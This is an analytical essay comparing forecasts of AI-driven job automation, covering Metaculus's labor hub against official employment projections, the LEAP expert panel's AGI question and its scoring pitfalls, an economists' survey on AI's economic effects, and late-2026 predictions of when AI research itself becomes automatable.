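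The choice of data source affects the forecast because the Bureau's survey leaves out self-employed people. A developer who quits to sell apps independently is no longer counted. The forecasters listed a rise in self-employment among their reasons for expecting a lower number.

The criteria also don't mention AI, so a recession that eliminated 100,000 developer jobs would lower the answer as much as AI that replaced the same number of developers.

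### What the Hub's forecasters expect

Metaculus built the Hub with Renaissance Philanthropy and the Schultz Family Foundation. The tournament behind it has 93 questions, counting each target year separately. Five are about software developers, three on employment and two on wages. Other questions cover working hours, unemployment among new graduates and how many workers will use AI daily.

Metaculus offers $35,000 in prizes: $5,000 for well-reasoned comments posted before September 2026, $10,000 payable in 2031 for near-term forecasts, and $20,000 payable in 2036 for long-term forecasts. A share of $20,000 in ten years is a weak incentive to research a question such as police employment. Metaculus also employs five Pro Forecasters, who have to explain their predictions. It chooses them from its top scorers with at least 75 scored questions.

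The number of forecasters per question ranged from 25 to 63 on December 5, 2026, with a median of 38. The site's statistics page gives a median of 27, but that figure has not changed since June. The table compares the December 5 forecasts for 2035 from Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* (2026) with the medians that Metaculus showed on June 5. All are percentage changes in US employment from 2025.

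| Occupation | June median | December median | Middle half of the December forecast | Forecasters in December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered nurses | +10.6 | +11.8 | +1.4 to +28.7 | 56 |
| Engineers | +1.6 | +4.9 | −8.0 to +22.8 | 52 |
| Physicians | +3.7 | +4.0 | −5.1 to +13.3 | 50 |
| Law enforcement | +7.1 | +3.1 | −4.9 to +14.8 | 51 |
| Construction workers | +4.7 | −0.7 | −16.3 to +11.6 | 48 |
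| Restaurant servers | +8.2 | −1.8 | −14.4 to +11.6 | 52 |
| Janitors and cleaners | −1.0 | −2.8 | −16.8 to +6.8 | 52 |
| K-12 teachers | −3.5 | −3.3 | −13.1 to +4.3 | 48 |
| General managers | −6.6 | −4.6 | −18.0 to +8.0 | 54 |
| Lawyers and law clerks | −9.0 | −5.2 | −19.0 to +7.8 | 53 |
| Laborers and movers | −3.5 | −6.5 | −22.6 to +6.5 | 49 |
| Designers | −0.8 | −7.9 | −25.7 to +6.2 | 50 |
| Services sales representatives | −7.9 | −8.8 | −27.2 to +3.1 | 45 |
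| Financial specialists | −2.8 | −9.7 | −26.8 to +3.6 | 48 |
| Software developers | −8.1 | −10.4 | −31.8 to +4.9 | 61 |
| All US employment | −2.0 | −2.2 | −11.3 to +4.5 | 61 |

The forecasters are very unsure. They give every occupation on the list, including software developers, at least a one-in-four chance of growing. Nurses are the only group they give more than a three-in-four chance.

None of the four jobs in the AI Impacts survey has its own question. The sales representatives here sell services such as insurance and advertising, so they are not a stand-in for retail salespersons.

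At launch, Metaculus announced that employment in the most AI-exposed occupations would shrink 17.2% by 2035, while employment in the least exposed would grow 4.6%. The word "exposed" is misleading because the occupations were grouped by their employment forecasts. The first figure is the average for the three occupations with the lowest forecasts, and the second is the average for the three with the highest. Two groups picked this way would differ even if AI had no effect on employment.

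The 17.2% fall forecast for the bottom three at launch was also smaller in later forecasts. The same calculation gives 8.3% on June 5 and 9.6% on December 5. The launch figures came from the first round of forecasting, when fewer people had probably taken part.

Forecasts for some individual occupations have moved as much. At launch, Metaculus listed restaurant servers among the growing occupations, but the median forecast for them fell ten points between June and December, while the number of forecasters rose from 31 to 52. The medians don't show whether earlier forecasters changed their minds or new ones were more pessimistic.

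### The gap with official projections

When the Hub launched, forecasters expected total US employment to fall about 3% by 2035. The Bureau of Labor Statistics was then projecting growth of 3.1% from 2024 to 2034. In August 2026, its *Employment Projections* (2026) raised this to 3.5% for 2025 to 2035, the decade the Hub covers. The December median forecast of −2.2% is 5.7 percentage points lower, a difference of nearly ten million jobs.

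The Bureau's official projections allow for AI, although Metaculus treats them as a baseline with little or no AI and attributes the gap mostly to AI. The Bureau expects AI to raise demand for data scientists and electricity, and to contribute to a 4% fall in office and administrative jobs. It generally makes such adjustments conservatively, for example when there is convincing evidence of a lasting change.

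Metaculus also asked what would happen to employment if AI stayed at roughly its 2026 level. The December median for 2035 was 0.7% growth, still 2.8 points below the official projection. By the forecasters' estimates, further AI progress therefore accounts for only about half of the gap. This split is rough because 61 people answered the main question and 48 answered the one about stalled AI. The rest of the gap could come from the spread of existing AI or a generally more pessimistic view of the economy. Forecasters on *What will the percent change in the US employment levels be* also listed falling birth rates as a reason for pessimism.

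The disagreement is also smaller than "growth versus decline" suggests. The Bureau publishes a single number, 3.5%, which lies within the middle half of the Hub's forecast. The forecasters give a little over a 25% chance that employment will grow at least that much.

Metaculus presented the Hub as a faster alternative to federal projections, which it said were updated every two years. The Bureau has actually issued a new ten-year projection for each starting year from 2023 to 2025, though that is still slow compared with a forecast that people can change daily.

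### The case of software developers

The Hub and the official figures probably differ most on software. The Hub's December medians for software developers' employment are −1.4% in 2027, −6.7% in 2030 and −10.4% in 2035. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 10% growth from 2025 to 2035 for a slightly broader group that also includes software testers.

Between June and December, the median forecast for 2035 fell by about two percentage points, but the range of likely outcomes narrowed considerably. The middle half of the forecast ran from −35% to +25% in June and from −32% to +5% in December. Forecasters now consider strong growth much less likely, and give less than a one-in-four chance of growth as fast as the Bureau projects. Individual forecasters still differ more from the combined forecast on developers than on any other occupation.

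The forecasters expect fewer jobs mostly because developers are expensive, so companies save a lot by cutting them, and because software firms adopt AI quickly. In Metaculus' *Software Developers*, the Pro Forecaster Nathan Metzger adds that developers have almost no chance of legal protection, and he expects them to be an early warning for other occupations.

Other forecasters argue that cheaper software will lead companies to start more projects, and that AI lets each engineer take on more work. Another Pro Forecaster, Adonis da Silva, thinks AI could be superb at software development within two years without eliminating developers' jobs. This view implies an early date for automatability but supports a mild forecast for employment.

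### Why employment is a poor substitute for automatability

Demand is the clearest reason why employment doesn't track automatability. The Boston University research group TPRI (2026) found that the number of developers needed for a given amount of software had been dropping while the number employed kept rising. Real software output was growing about 9.3% a year, faster than productivity.

Employment growth is roughly output growth minus productivity growth. If output kept growing at 9.3% a year, developers' productivity would have to rise about 8.3% a year to produce the Bureau's 10% job growth over the decade, and about 10.5% a year to produce the Hub's 10.4% decline. The two opposing forecasts therefore differ by only about two percentage points of annual productivity growth. Neither rate implies that a machine can do the whole job. Faster productivity growth would probably also make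 software cheaper and increase output, which makes the effect on jobs even harder to predict.

The Hub's forecasters expect developers' median hourly pay to rise 9.7% by 2035, even as their numbers fall. Frazier and Turan (2026) discuss this combination as a "wage paradox" on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Deger Turan runs Metaculus). If unaided machines could do the whole job better and more cheaply, employers would have little reason to pay people more for it, so the typical forecaster may be imagining developers who work with AI. But the median wage would also rise if companies stopped hiring juniors, who earn the least.

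Laws can keep people employed in jobs that machines could do. Fortune (2026) reports 7,469 open radiology jobs in the US in May 2026 and average pay of $571,000, up 9% in a year, although AI experts had said years earlier that the career had no future. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, says the pessimists mistook the task of reading scans for the whole job. West (2025), in *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, points out that the law bars patients from replacing a human radiologist with AI. If the law is what protects the job, radiologists would stay in demand even if machines could do all of their work, so the number employed would not show what machines can do.

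Similarly, the Hub's forecasters expect only a small decline in teaching jobs because they think parents and schools will want a person in the classroom. The AI Impacts definition excludes such advantages of being human, so the forecast is a poor guide to when teaching will be fully automatable.

Adoption takes time even without legal barriers. The Pro Forecaster Patrick Molgaard gives the example of photographic process workers, whose numbers took five years to halve, from 2010 to 2015, although technology had already made their main task practically obsolete. Metaculus' forecasters also expect some "dark leisure" that headcounts would not show, where people finish their work sooner with AI and stay at their desks doing something else.

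Employment can also fall without any automation. In the comments on a Manifold market about whether the US would lose 200,000 truck drivers, one user noted that a large trucking company had just gone bankrupt, which would add to the losses. Another asked about drivers who stay at the same company as supervisors of self-driving trucks. Such drivers would leave the occupation because of automation but remain employed.

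For manual work, robots' price and availability matter as much as their abilities. Forecasters on the Metaculus question *What will the percent change in people employed as laborers and movers* doubt that humanoid robots are ready for mass deployment, which raises their employment forecast for 2030. They also expect companies to be able to lease robots at a reasonable price, which lowers their forecast for 2035.

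### Questions that ask for automation dates

Few questions on forecasting platforms are about when work will be automated, and most of those have very few participants. Their test for automation also tends to be employment or adoption.

Manifold's *Will the trucking industry be automated by end of 2030?* will be resolved subjectively by its creator, who will look for a dramatic fall in the number of truckers. Another Manifold market, *Will AI automate all remote jobs*, has a deadline of January 1, 2027, and excludes jobs that legally require a human. The AI systems must be on sale and in use at scale, and the answer will be "no" if even one remote job still needs a person.

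Metaculus' *When will the US labor force participation rate fall below 10%?* is probably the closest equivalent to the AI Impacts question about all human labor. The participation rate counts people who have a job or are looking for one, so it would not fall if machines took every job and everybody kept applying for work. It could also fall while people were still better than machines at many jobs, if most people could afford to stop working.

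Manifold has three markets on the year in which AI will take 25%, 50% and 90% of human jobs. Each share counts as reached when a broad measure of unemployment hits that percentage, or when labor force participation falls by that percentage from its 2024 level, whether or not AI is the cause. Pandemic lockdowns pushed the same unemployment measure to nearly 23% in April 2020, close to the 25% threshold.

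Metaculus' *What % of current workers will be replaced by AI systems* (2024) fixes the year at 2030 and has forecasters predict the share of workers replaced by AI doing "end-to-end labor". The most concrete test is the Remote Labor Index, used in Manifold's *In what year will Remote Labor Index automation rate reaches 80%?* In this benchmark, people judge whether a reasonable client would accept an AI system's finished project as at least as good as the human standard.

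| What has to happen | Forecast | Participants | Date of forecast | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucking industry automated by end of 2030 | 29% chance | 30 | March 2026 | Manifold |
| AI reaches 80% on the Remote Labor Index | 65% chance that the year is 2027 | 7 | March 2026 | Manifold |
| AI takes 25% of jobs | Median about 2048 | 6 | February 2026 | Manifold |
| AI takes 50% of jobs | Median about 2054 | 3 | May 2025 | Manifold |
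| AI takes 90% of jobs | Median about 2052 | 4 | April 2026 | Manifold |
| US participation rate falls below 10% | Median March 2072 | 48 | June 2026 | Metaculus |
| AI replaces some share of workers in 2030 | Median 14.1% | 22 | July 2025 | Metaculus |

The medians for the three job-loss markets are estimates based on the traders' probabilities for each decade, because the dates that Manifold displays appear to be averages. According to these medians, 90% of jobs will be lost before 50% are, which is impossible. Each market has only three or four traders, so nobody has had much reason to correct this. The options stop at 2099, so traders could not choose "later" or "never".

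Even the Metaculus date for participation is very uncertain, since the middle half of the forecast runs from 2043 to 2197. Questions on the site that attract few forecasters can also produce contradictory forecasts. In June 2026, nine forecasters expected a US participation rate of 50.1% in 2035, a fifth lower than in 2024, while the Hub's forecasters expected total employment to fall by only 2%. Both could be right only if the adult population grew by more than a fifth.

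Broad questions about AI attract far more forecasters. By June 2026, about 1,900 people had forecast on Metaculus when artificial general intelligence would arrive, with a median of November 2032. *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (Anthony, 2016) drew 2,800 forecasters, who gave parity before 2040 a 96% chance as of November 2025. Neither group was forecasting when machines would be cheaper than surgeons or shop assistants.

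One market tested feasibility directly. In Manifold's *Will LLMs be better than typical white-collar workers on all computer tasks*, 100 traders bet on whether, before 2026, AI could beat people at every computer task that takes a typical office worker ten minutes. The creator planned to invite counterexamples and judge them, and resolved the market as "no" in January 2026. One good counterexample would refute this claim, so the market could be resolved without waiting for employers to adopt AI. But this method only tests systems that people can access, and the result depends on the creator's judgment.

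The Metaculus question *When will an AI program be better than humans* concerned one skilled activity, making forecasts on Metaculus itself. The community's estimate was August 2032, but Metaculus annulled the question, so it never produced a result.

Other questions depend on what a document says about automation rather than on automation itself. One Manifold market depends on whether, by the end of 2040, international bodies describe human labor in some field as obsolete or uncompetitive because of AI. In Manifold's *Will the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI estimate 50% chance*, traders bet on whether the next AI Impacts survey will put full automation of labor after 2080. By December 2025, four traders had taken part, and the price implied a 69% chance that the survey would do so.

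## Standing panels of experts and superforecasters

A standing panel has chosen members who are questioned repeatedly, so if the forecast moves, the organizers can check whether the same people changed their minds. The group forecasting on Metaculus, by contrast, changes from month to month, because anyone can join and nobody has to come back. The Forecasting Research Institute started a standing panel on AI, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in June 2025.

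### Who sits on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's white paper, describes LEAP as a monthly survey, and the institute plans to run it for three years. Waves have been slightly less frequent than monthly, since the tenth closed in July 2026.

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, collected in August and September 2025. Of these experts, 97 did research at policy think tanks, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 57 worked in the AI industry. Fewer than a quarter were therefore computer scientists, whereas the AI Impacts survey went only to people who had published at AI venues. Wave 2 also included 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

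A superforecaster is someone with an unusually accurate record in forecasting contests. Those contests were mostly about world politics, and skill at forecasting politics may not carry over to technology. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress more than AI experts had.

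An expert's field seems to matter less than one might expect. In the first three waves, the institute compared the four fields in pairs on each suitable question. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, whereas chance alone would produce about 20.

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the first wave about how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the same people were surveyed twice, the institute could also see that 15% had moved up by more than one level and 11% had moved down by more than one, which two separate samples would not have shown.

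The comparison includes only people who answered both waves, and 335 experts and superforecasters answered the second. If people who lose interest in AI are more likely to drop out, the remaining panel will gradually become more impressed by AI even if nobody changes their mind.

### AGI defined by occupations

In the eighth wave, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the institute asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with many meanings. It defined AGI in terms of occupations, which makes the question resemble the AI Impacts question about full automation of labor (FAOL):

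| | AGI in the LEAP question | FAOL in the AI Impacts survey |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations | Every primarily non-physical one | Every one |
| Tasks | At least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each | The whole occupation |
| Human standard | The 90th-percentile professional, at 2025 performance | Human workers |
| Cost | Up to five times that of equivalent human labor | Lower than that of human workers |
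| Existence | The system must be on sale | Somebody could build the machines |

AGI in this sense would not make every office job fully automatable. In an occupation with 24 non-physical tasks, the system could fail at two and still meet the definition. It could also cost an employer $250 for work that a person does for $50, so many employers would have no reason to switch.

The criteria are strict in other respects. The system has to outperform someone who is better at the job than nine in ten colleagues. A single system also has to work for every occupation on the list. Gruetzemacher and colleagues' respondents expected a single system to take longer than many systems to cover the same share of tasks.

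Of the four jobs in the AI Impacts survey, only AI researcher is clearly non-physical. Truck drivers and surgeons do physical work, and retail salespersons are hard to classify because they spend part of the day talking and part moving stock. A footnote to the institute's results also loosely describes AGI as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile.

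The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it did, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

### What "if it happens" does to the date

The year 2050 is not an even-odds date for AGI. It comes from a question that told respondents to assume AGI would arrive before 2100, so it leaves out the 20% chance that it won't. To get the overall chance for a given year, one multiplies the conditional chance by 80%:

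| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. Linear interpolation between the 2050 and 2065 figures gives a date of 2057 or 2058, so dropping the condition delays the date by seven or eight years. This estimate is approximate because the product of two medians can differ from the median of the individual forecasters' products. For superforecasters, the same multiplication gives a 40% chance by 2047.

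Dates that assume the event will happen are more misleading when forecasters disagree about whether it will happen at all. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 90% chance before 2100 and a median date of 2055 if it happens, while another gives it a 30% chance and a median date of 2040. The second forecaster might think that AGI will come soon if current methods are good enough and otherwise not for centuries. This forecaster gives AGI only a 15% chance by 2040 and less than a 50% chance by any date this century, but someone who saw only the median dates would think they were the more confident of the two that AGI will arrive.

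The panel's next wave provides an example, on a different subject, of groups giving the same conditional median date but different overall chances. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts gave a median 62% chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050, and superforecasters gave 70%. Both groups gave 2035 as the median date if such an event happens by 2050. The overall chances by 2035 are therefore about 31% for experts and 35% for superforecasters.

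With the condition removed, the panel's date for AGI is about a decade later than 2047, the date AI researchers gave in 2023 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). This is odd because HLMI covers physical work, allows no exceptions and requires machines to be cheaper than people, and because the panel had seen two and a half more years of rapid progress. The panel's mix of professions may explain some of the gap. The mention of "every" occupation might matter too, given how late the AI Impacts dates for FAOL were.

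### Questions about driving and office jobs

LEAP's questions about particular kinds of work mostly measure adoption or employment. In the first wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of US ride-hailing trips autonomous vehicles would provide. The share was 0.27% in late 2024. The median expert expected 20% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 12%. Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also co-authors LEAP's research, discusses the question in the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

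A figure of 20% could mean that the cars can drive in only a few cities, or that they can drive anywhere but companies haven't built enough of them. In either case, the figure doesn't show when truck drivers' jobs could be fully automated, because truck drivers also deal with loading and paperwork.

The median expert expected US white-collar employment to grow 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if past trends continued. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the fourth wave, which covered hiring at technology companies. A later wave covered robotics. The two waves after the AGI question covered AI's risks and benefits rather than jobs.

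### Predicting what the panel will say

The 80% is the forecast probability that more than half of LEAP panelists would agree that AGI exists before 2100, which is different from the probability that AGI will exist. The institute relies on the panel's opinion because nobody is likely to test an AI system against top professionals in every office job. This gives the question a definite answer that forecasters can be scored on.

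But each forecast now combines a belief about AI with a belief about how other people will judge it. A panelist who expects AGI in 2045, followed by five years of argument about whether it counts, should answer 2050. The institute has planned three years of LEAP, so a vote in 2050 would require the panel to last much longer, probably with few of its present members.

This distinction is easy to miss, as an earlier LEAP question shows. In the first wave, respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and predicted what percentage of panelists would choose each one at the end of 2030 as the closest to reality. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute's report presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

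Yarrow Bouchard, a reader, spotted the problem, and titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through it with an example. Imagine a panelist who gives rapid progress a 23% chance and thinks the panel is fallible, with some bias toward calling progress rapid. That one person could correctly give three different numbers:

- **The chance that progress will be rapid** is 23%.
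- **The chance that the panel will call it rapid** is 36%. This assumes a 90% chance of the panel saying so if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it isn't: 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2.
- **The expected share of panelists who will call it rapid** is 37%. This assumes that 49 of 57 panelists would say so if progress is rapid and 13 if it isn't: (0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13) / 57.

The best answer to the question about shares also depends on the scoring rule. The institute uses squared error, which rewards the average of 37%. A rule based on the plain size of the error would reward the more likely of the two outcomes, 13 panelists, or 23%. (titotal's own totals for the two rules, 35% and 20%, fit 11 panelists rather than 13.)

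Under the same assumptions, a panelist who answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had almost no chance, because 13 of the 57 panelists, or about 23%, would call progress rapid even if it wasn't. The published 23% therefore can't be converted into a probability without knowing how much each expert trusted the panel's judgment. The assumptions are invented, so the example doesn't show that the experts thought rapid progress was this unlikely.

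It is also unclear whether respondents answered the question as written. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted to misreading it. titotal concludes that nobody can be sure which question respondents were answering.

The institute corrected the wording in three places, and the report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The institute also explained to titotal why it had used this approach, and titotal accepted parts of the defense. It argued that if LEAP asked only for people's own views of progress, nobody could score the answers, because experts may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has advanced. Ezra Karger, an economist who works on LEAP, argued that predictions about a panel are useful even from someone who will call progress rapid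 no matter what happens, because that person may still predict accurately what colleagues will say. The institute added that this was one of 18 questions and that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings.

All of that is reasonable, but the answers still can't be used as probabilities of rapid progress. A forecast that half the panel will say "rapid" could come from someone who expects the panel to be divided whatever happens, or from someone who gives rapid progress a 50% chance and expects the panel to recognize it if it occurs. titotal suggests first asking for each respondent's own probability, then asking questions about the panel that can be scored. The difference between the answers would show how far each respondent trusts the panel.

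The 2026 question on AGI avoids the mix-up between chances and shares because forecasters give the probability that a majority of the panel will agree AGI has arrived. It still doesn't separate AGI arriving from the panel agreeing that it has. This probably matters less over 75 years than over five, because experts would have longer to agree.

### Economists and others on AI progress and work

Karger also co-led a one-time survey that separates what AI will be able to do from how it will affect the economy. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected answers between October 2025 and February 2026. After checking qualifications, they kept 69 economists, 27 AI company staff and 25 AI policy researchers, alongside 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public.

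The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour for five to ten hours, but only about 3% of the 4,866 experts contacted completed it, compared with 15% for the latest AI Impacts survey. Those who completed it had time to read definitions and write out their reasons, and the researchers asked them to fix answers that contradicted each other.

Respondents considered three scenarios for AI capabilities at the end of 2030:

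- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days. Robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance software engineers, customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers, and robots can help in any home or factory.

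An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today, whether or not anyone uses it. Under the rapid scenario, several named occupations would therefore be close to fully automatable by 2030. On average, economists gave this scenario a 14.0% chance, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%. Respondents chose the scenario that fit best overall, so these figures are not forecasts for paralegals or clerks. Someone who expected AI to master office work while robots lagged behind might well choose "moderate".

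The percentages in this survey also refer to what a panel of experts would judge the best match. But respondents gave probabilities, and the averages were lower than in LEAP's first wave, where experts answered 23% and the public 26%. The lower averages are what one would expect if some LEAP respondents had predicted shares of a fallible panel, though the two surveys reached different people.

In the comments on titotal's post, Bouchard separately objects to scenarios of this kind. LEAP's slow scenario already had household robots making coffee and loading dishwashers, which many experts might consider unlikely by 2030 if asked directly. People who expect less can still choose "slow", but making it the lowest option may suggest to them that it is the cautious view.

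The typical respondent in every group expected labor force participation to fall only slightly, by about as much as an aging population would cause anyway. Experts expected it to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050 if progress is rapid. Karger and colleagues attribute about half of that drop, or around ten million lost jobs, to AI. This implies that participation would fall to 58% or 59% by 2050 even without AI.

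Even when these experts imagined machines surpassing people at most tasks in 2030, they expected more than half of adults to be working or looking for work 20 years later. They did not assume that employment in an occupation ends once it can be automated. The exact figure is uncertain, though. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, and when the researchers reweighted the answers to correct for this, the forecasts of labor force participation became more extreme by a moderate to large amount.

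### Disagreement over capability or over its effects

Forecasts of jobs in 2050 can differ because people disagree about what machines will be able to do, or about how machines with given abilities would affect jobs. Suppose two forecasters both expect labor force participation to be 50% after rapid progress and 60% otherwise. If one gives rapid progress a 60% chance and the other gives it 10%, their overall forecasts are 54% and 59%, and the gap comes entirely from their disagreement about how likely rapid progress is.

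Suppose two forecasters both give rapid progress a 15% chance and expect 60% participation without it. If one expects rapid progress to lower participation to 45% and the other expects no effect, their overall forecasts are about 58% and 60%. These forecasts look similar despite the 15-point disagreement about the rapid scenario because both forecasters consider that scenario unlikely.

Karger and colleagues found that more of the variation in experts' long-run forecasts came from different expectations within each scenario than from different probabilities assigned to the scenarios. This contradicts Cunningham's 2025 argument that forecasters mostly agree on the economics and differ on how capable AI will become.

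Their growth forecasts show the same pattern. These are median forecasts of annual US GDP growth:

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, if rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

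The groups nearly agree in their overall forecasts for the next few years, and differ most about the late 2040s after rapid progress. People within a group differ more than the groups do. The median economist gave growth in that last case a one-in-ten chance of falling below 1% and a one-in-ten chance of exceeding 7%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that LEAP's experts, answering a similar question in summer 2026, gave a median of 5% for growth in advanced economies in 2050 after rapid progress. That is close to the figure for AI company staff and policy researchers.

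Experts also disagree about capability. Among AI company staff and policy researchers, the middle half of the answers for the slow scenario ranged from 16.5% to 60%. The method understates this disagreement because the scenarios describe AI in 2030, while the long-run outcomes are for 2050. Under the rapid scenario, one economist might expect progress to stall after a rapid start, while another might expect machines to be able to do every job by 2040. The comparison would count their different forecasts for 2050 as a dispute about economics. A second set of scenarios, describing what AI can do in 2050, would show how much of that dispute is about capability.

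## When AI research itself will be automatable

AI researcher is the only occupation in the AI Impacts survey that the respondents know firsthand. In 2023 they expected it to become fully automatable later than truck driving, retail sales or surgery, with a 50% chance reached somewhere between 2053 and 2116. By November 2026, some forecasters expected machines to be able to do the job in 2027 or 2028. Part of this gap is due to three years of progress, and part is due to forecasters defining the job differently.

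### The job and its parts

The forecast date for automating the job of AI researcher was not firm. In the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, it moved about 22 years earlier in the fixed-probabilities group, the biggest change for any of the four jobs. The combined forecast also moved a lot. Grace and colleagues chart the long-range milestones in order of how far their dates shifted, and AI researcher falls between high-level machine intelligence (13 years earlier) and full automation of labor (48 years earlier).

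This was also the question people skipped most often. About one in ten of the fixed-probabilities group left it blank. Some may have thought the answer was "never", and others may have had no idea. If all of them had answered "never", the group's averaged curve would reach 50% in the year it now reaches 56%, which could be several years later.

The same survey asked about pieces of an AI researcher's work. These are the even-odds dates from the combined 2023 forecast:

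| What a machine would have to do | Even-odds date |
|---|---|
| Download and fine-tune an open-source language model on its own | By 2028 |
| Replicate a high-quality machine learning paper | 2035 |
| Research and write a high-quality machine learning paper | 2042 |
| Do an AI researcher's whole job | Between 2053 and 2116 |

Respondents therefore expected at least 11 years, and perhaps as many as 74, between a machine that can carry out and write up a good study and one that can do an AI researcher's whole job. They expected machines to be able to fine-tune a model at least 25 years before they could do the whole job.

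Only the question about the occupation requires machines to be cheaper than people. The job also includes work that never appears in a paper, such as advising students and deciding which projects get computing time. But it's hard to see why this work would take decades longer to automate than the research itself. Part of the gap may come from asking about an occupation instead of tasks, as with HLMI and FAOL.

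The date when AI research becomes automatable also matters for other occupations. Survey respondents were given an argument that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. If it is, many other jobs would probably become automatable soon after AI research does.

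### What the late-2026 forecasts are about

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has made one of the boldest forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when there will be a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. All of the authors think it will likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the author with the earliest dates, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

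That definition compares AI working alone with people working without AI. A company that could use both might still keep some researchers if they added anything to the machines' work.

OpenAI has set a target rather than made a forecast. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This system would "work under human supervision", so it could meet the target without meeting the survey's requirement that machines be unaided. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its earlier goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

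The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

The researcher Ege Erdil is more cautious. In a debate that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Neither of Erdil's forecasts is specifically about when AI researchers' work will be automated.

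| Forecaster | Event | Date or chance | Main difference from "fully automatable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Company would choose AI alone over the best human researchers alone | Likely in 2027 | Compares AI with the world's best researchers |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | Covers far more than one job |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 | Works under supervision |
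| Patel | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | Within about two years | No cost condition |
| Erdil | Intelligence explosion beyond any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | Covers every kind of expertise |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 | Covers all work |

AI research uses a lot of AI, which can be expensive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) puts the median researcher's use at $2,400 a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports bills of up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users. The company pays this on top of the researcher's salary, though running its own models presumably costs it less than the list price. A machine could therefore do the whole job very well and still fail the survey's test for a while because it cost too much.

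### What the forecasters stand to gain

The AI Futures Project is known for a scenario in which AI takes off in 2027, and its update uses the new forecast to argue for an urgent pause in AI development. An early date supports both the scenario and the case for a pause. But the group has also published evidence against its scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

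OpenAI sells the agents that it hopes to turn into an automated researcher, and it uses its own measurements to judge whether it has met its goals. Patel's income depends on an audience, and a startling forecast attracts one. The sponsors of Patel's September episode *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026) include Grok Bot, a product of the AI company xAI. Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work. That would be a reason to predict early automation, so Erdil's later date is a little more credible.

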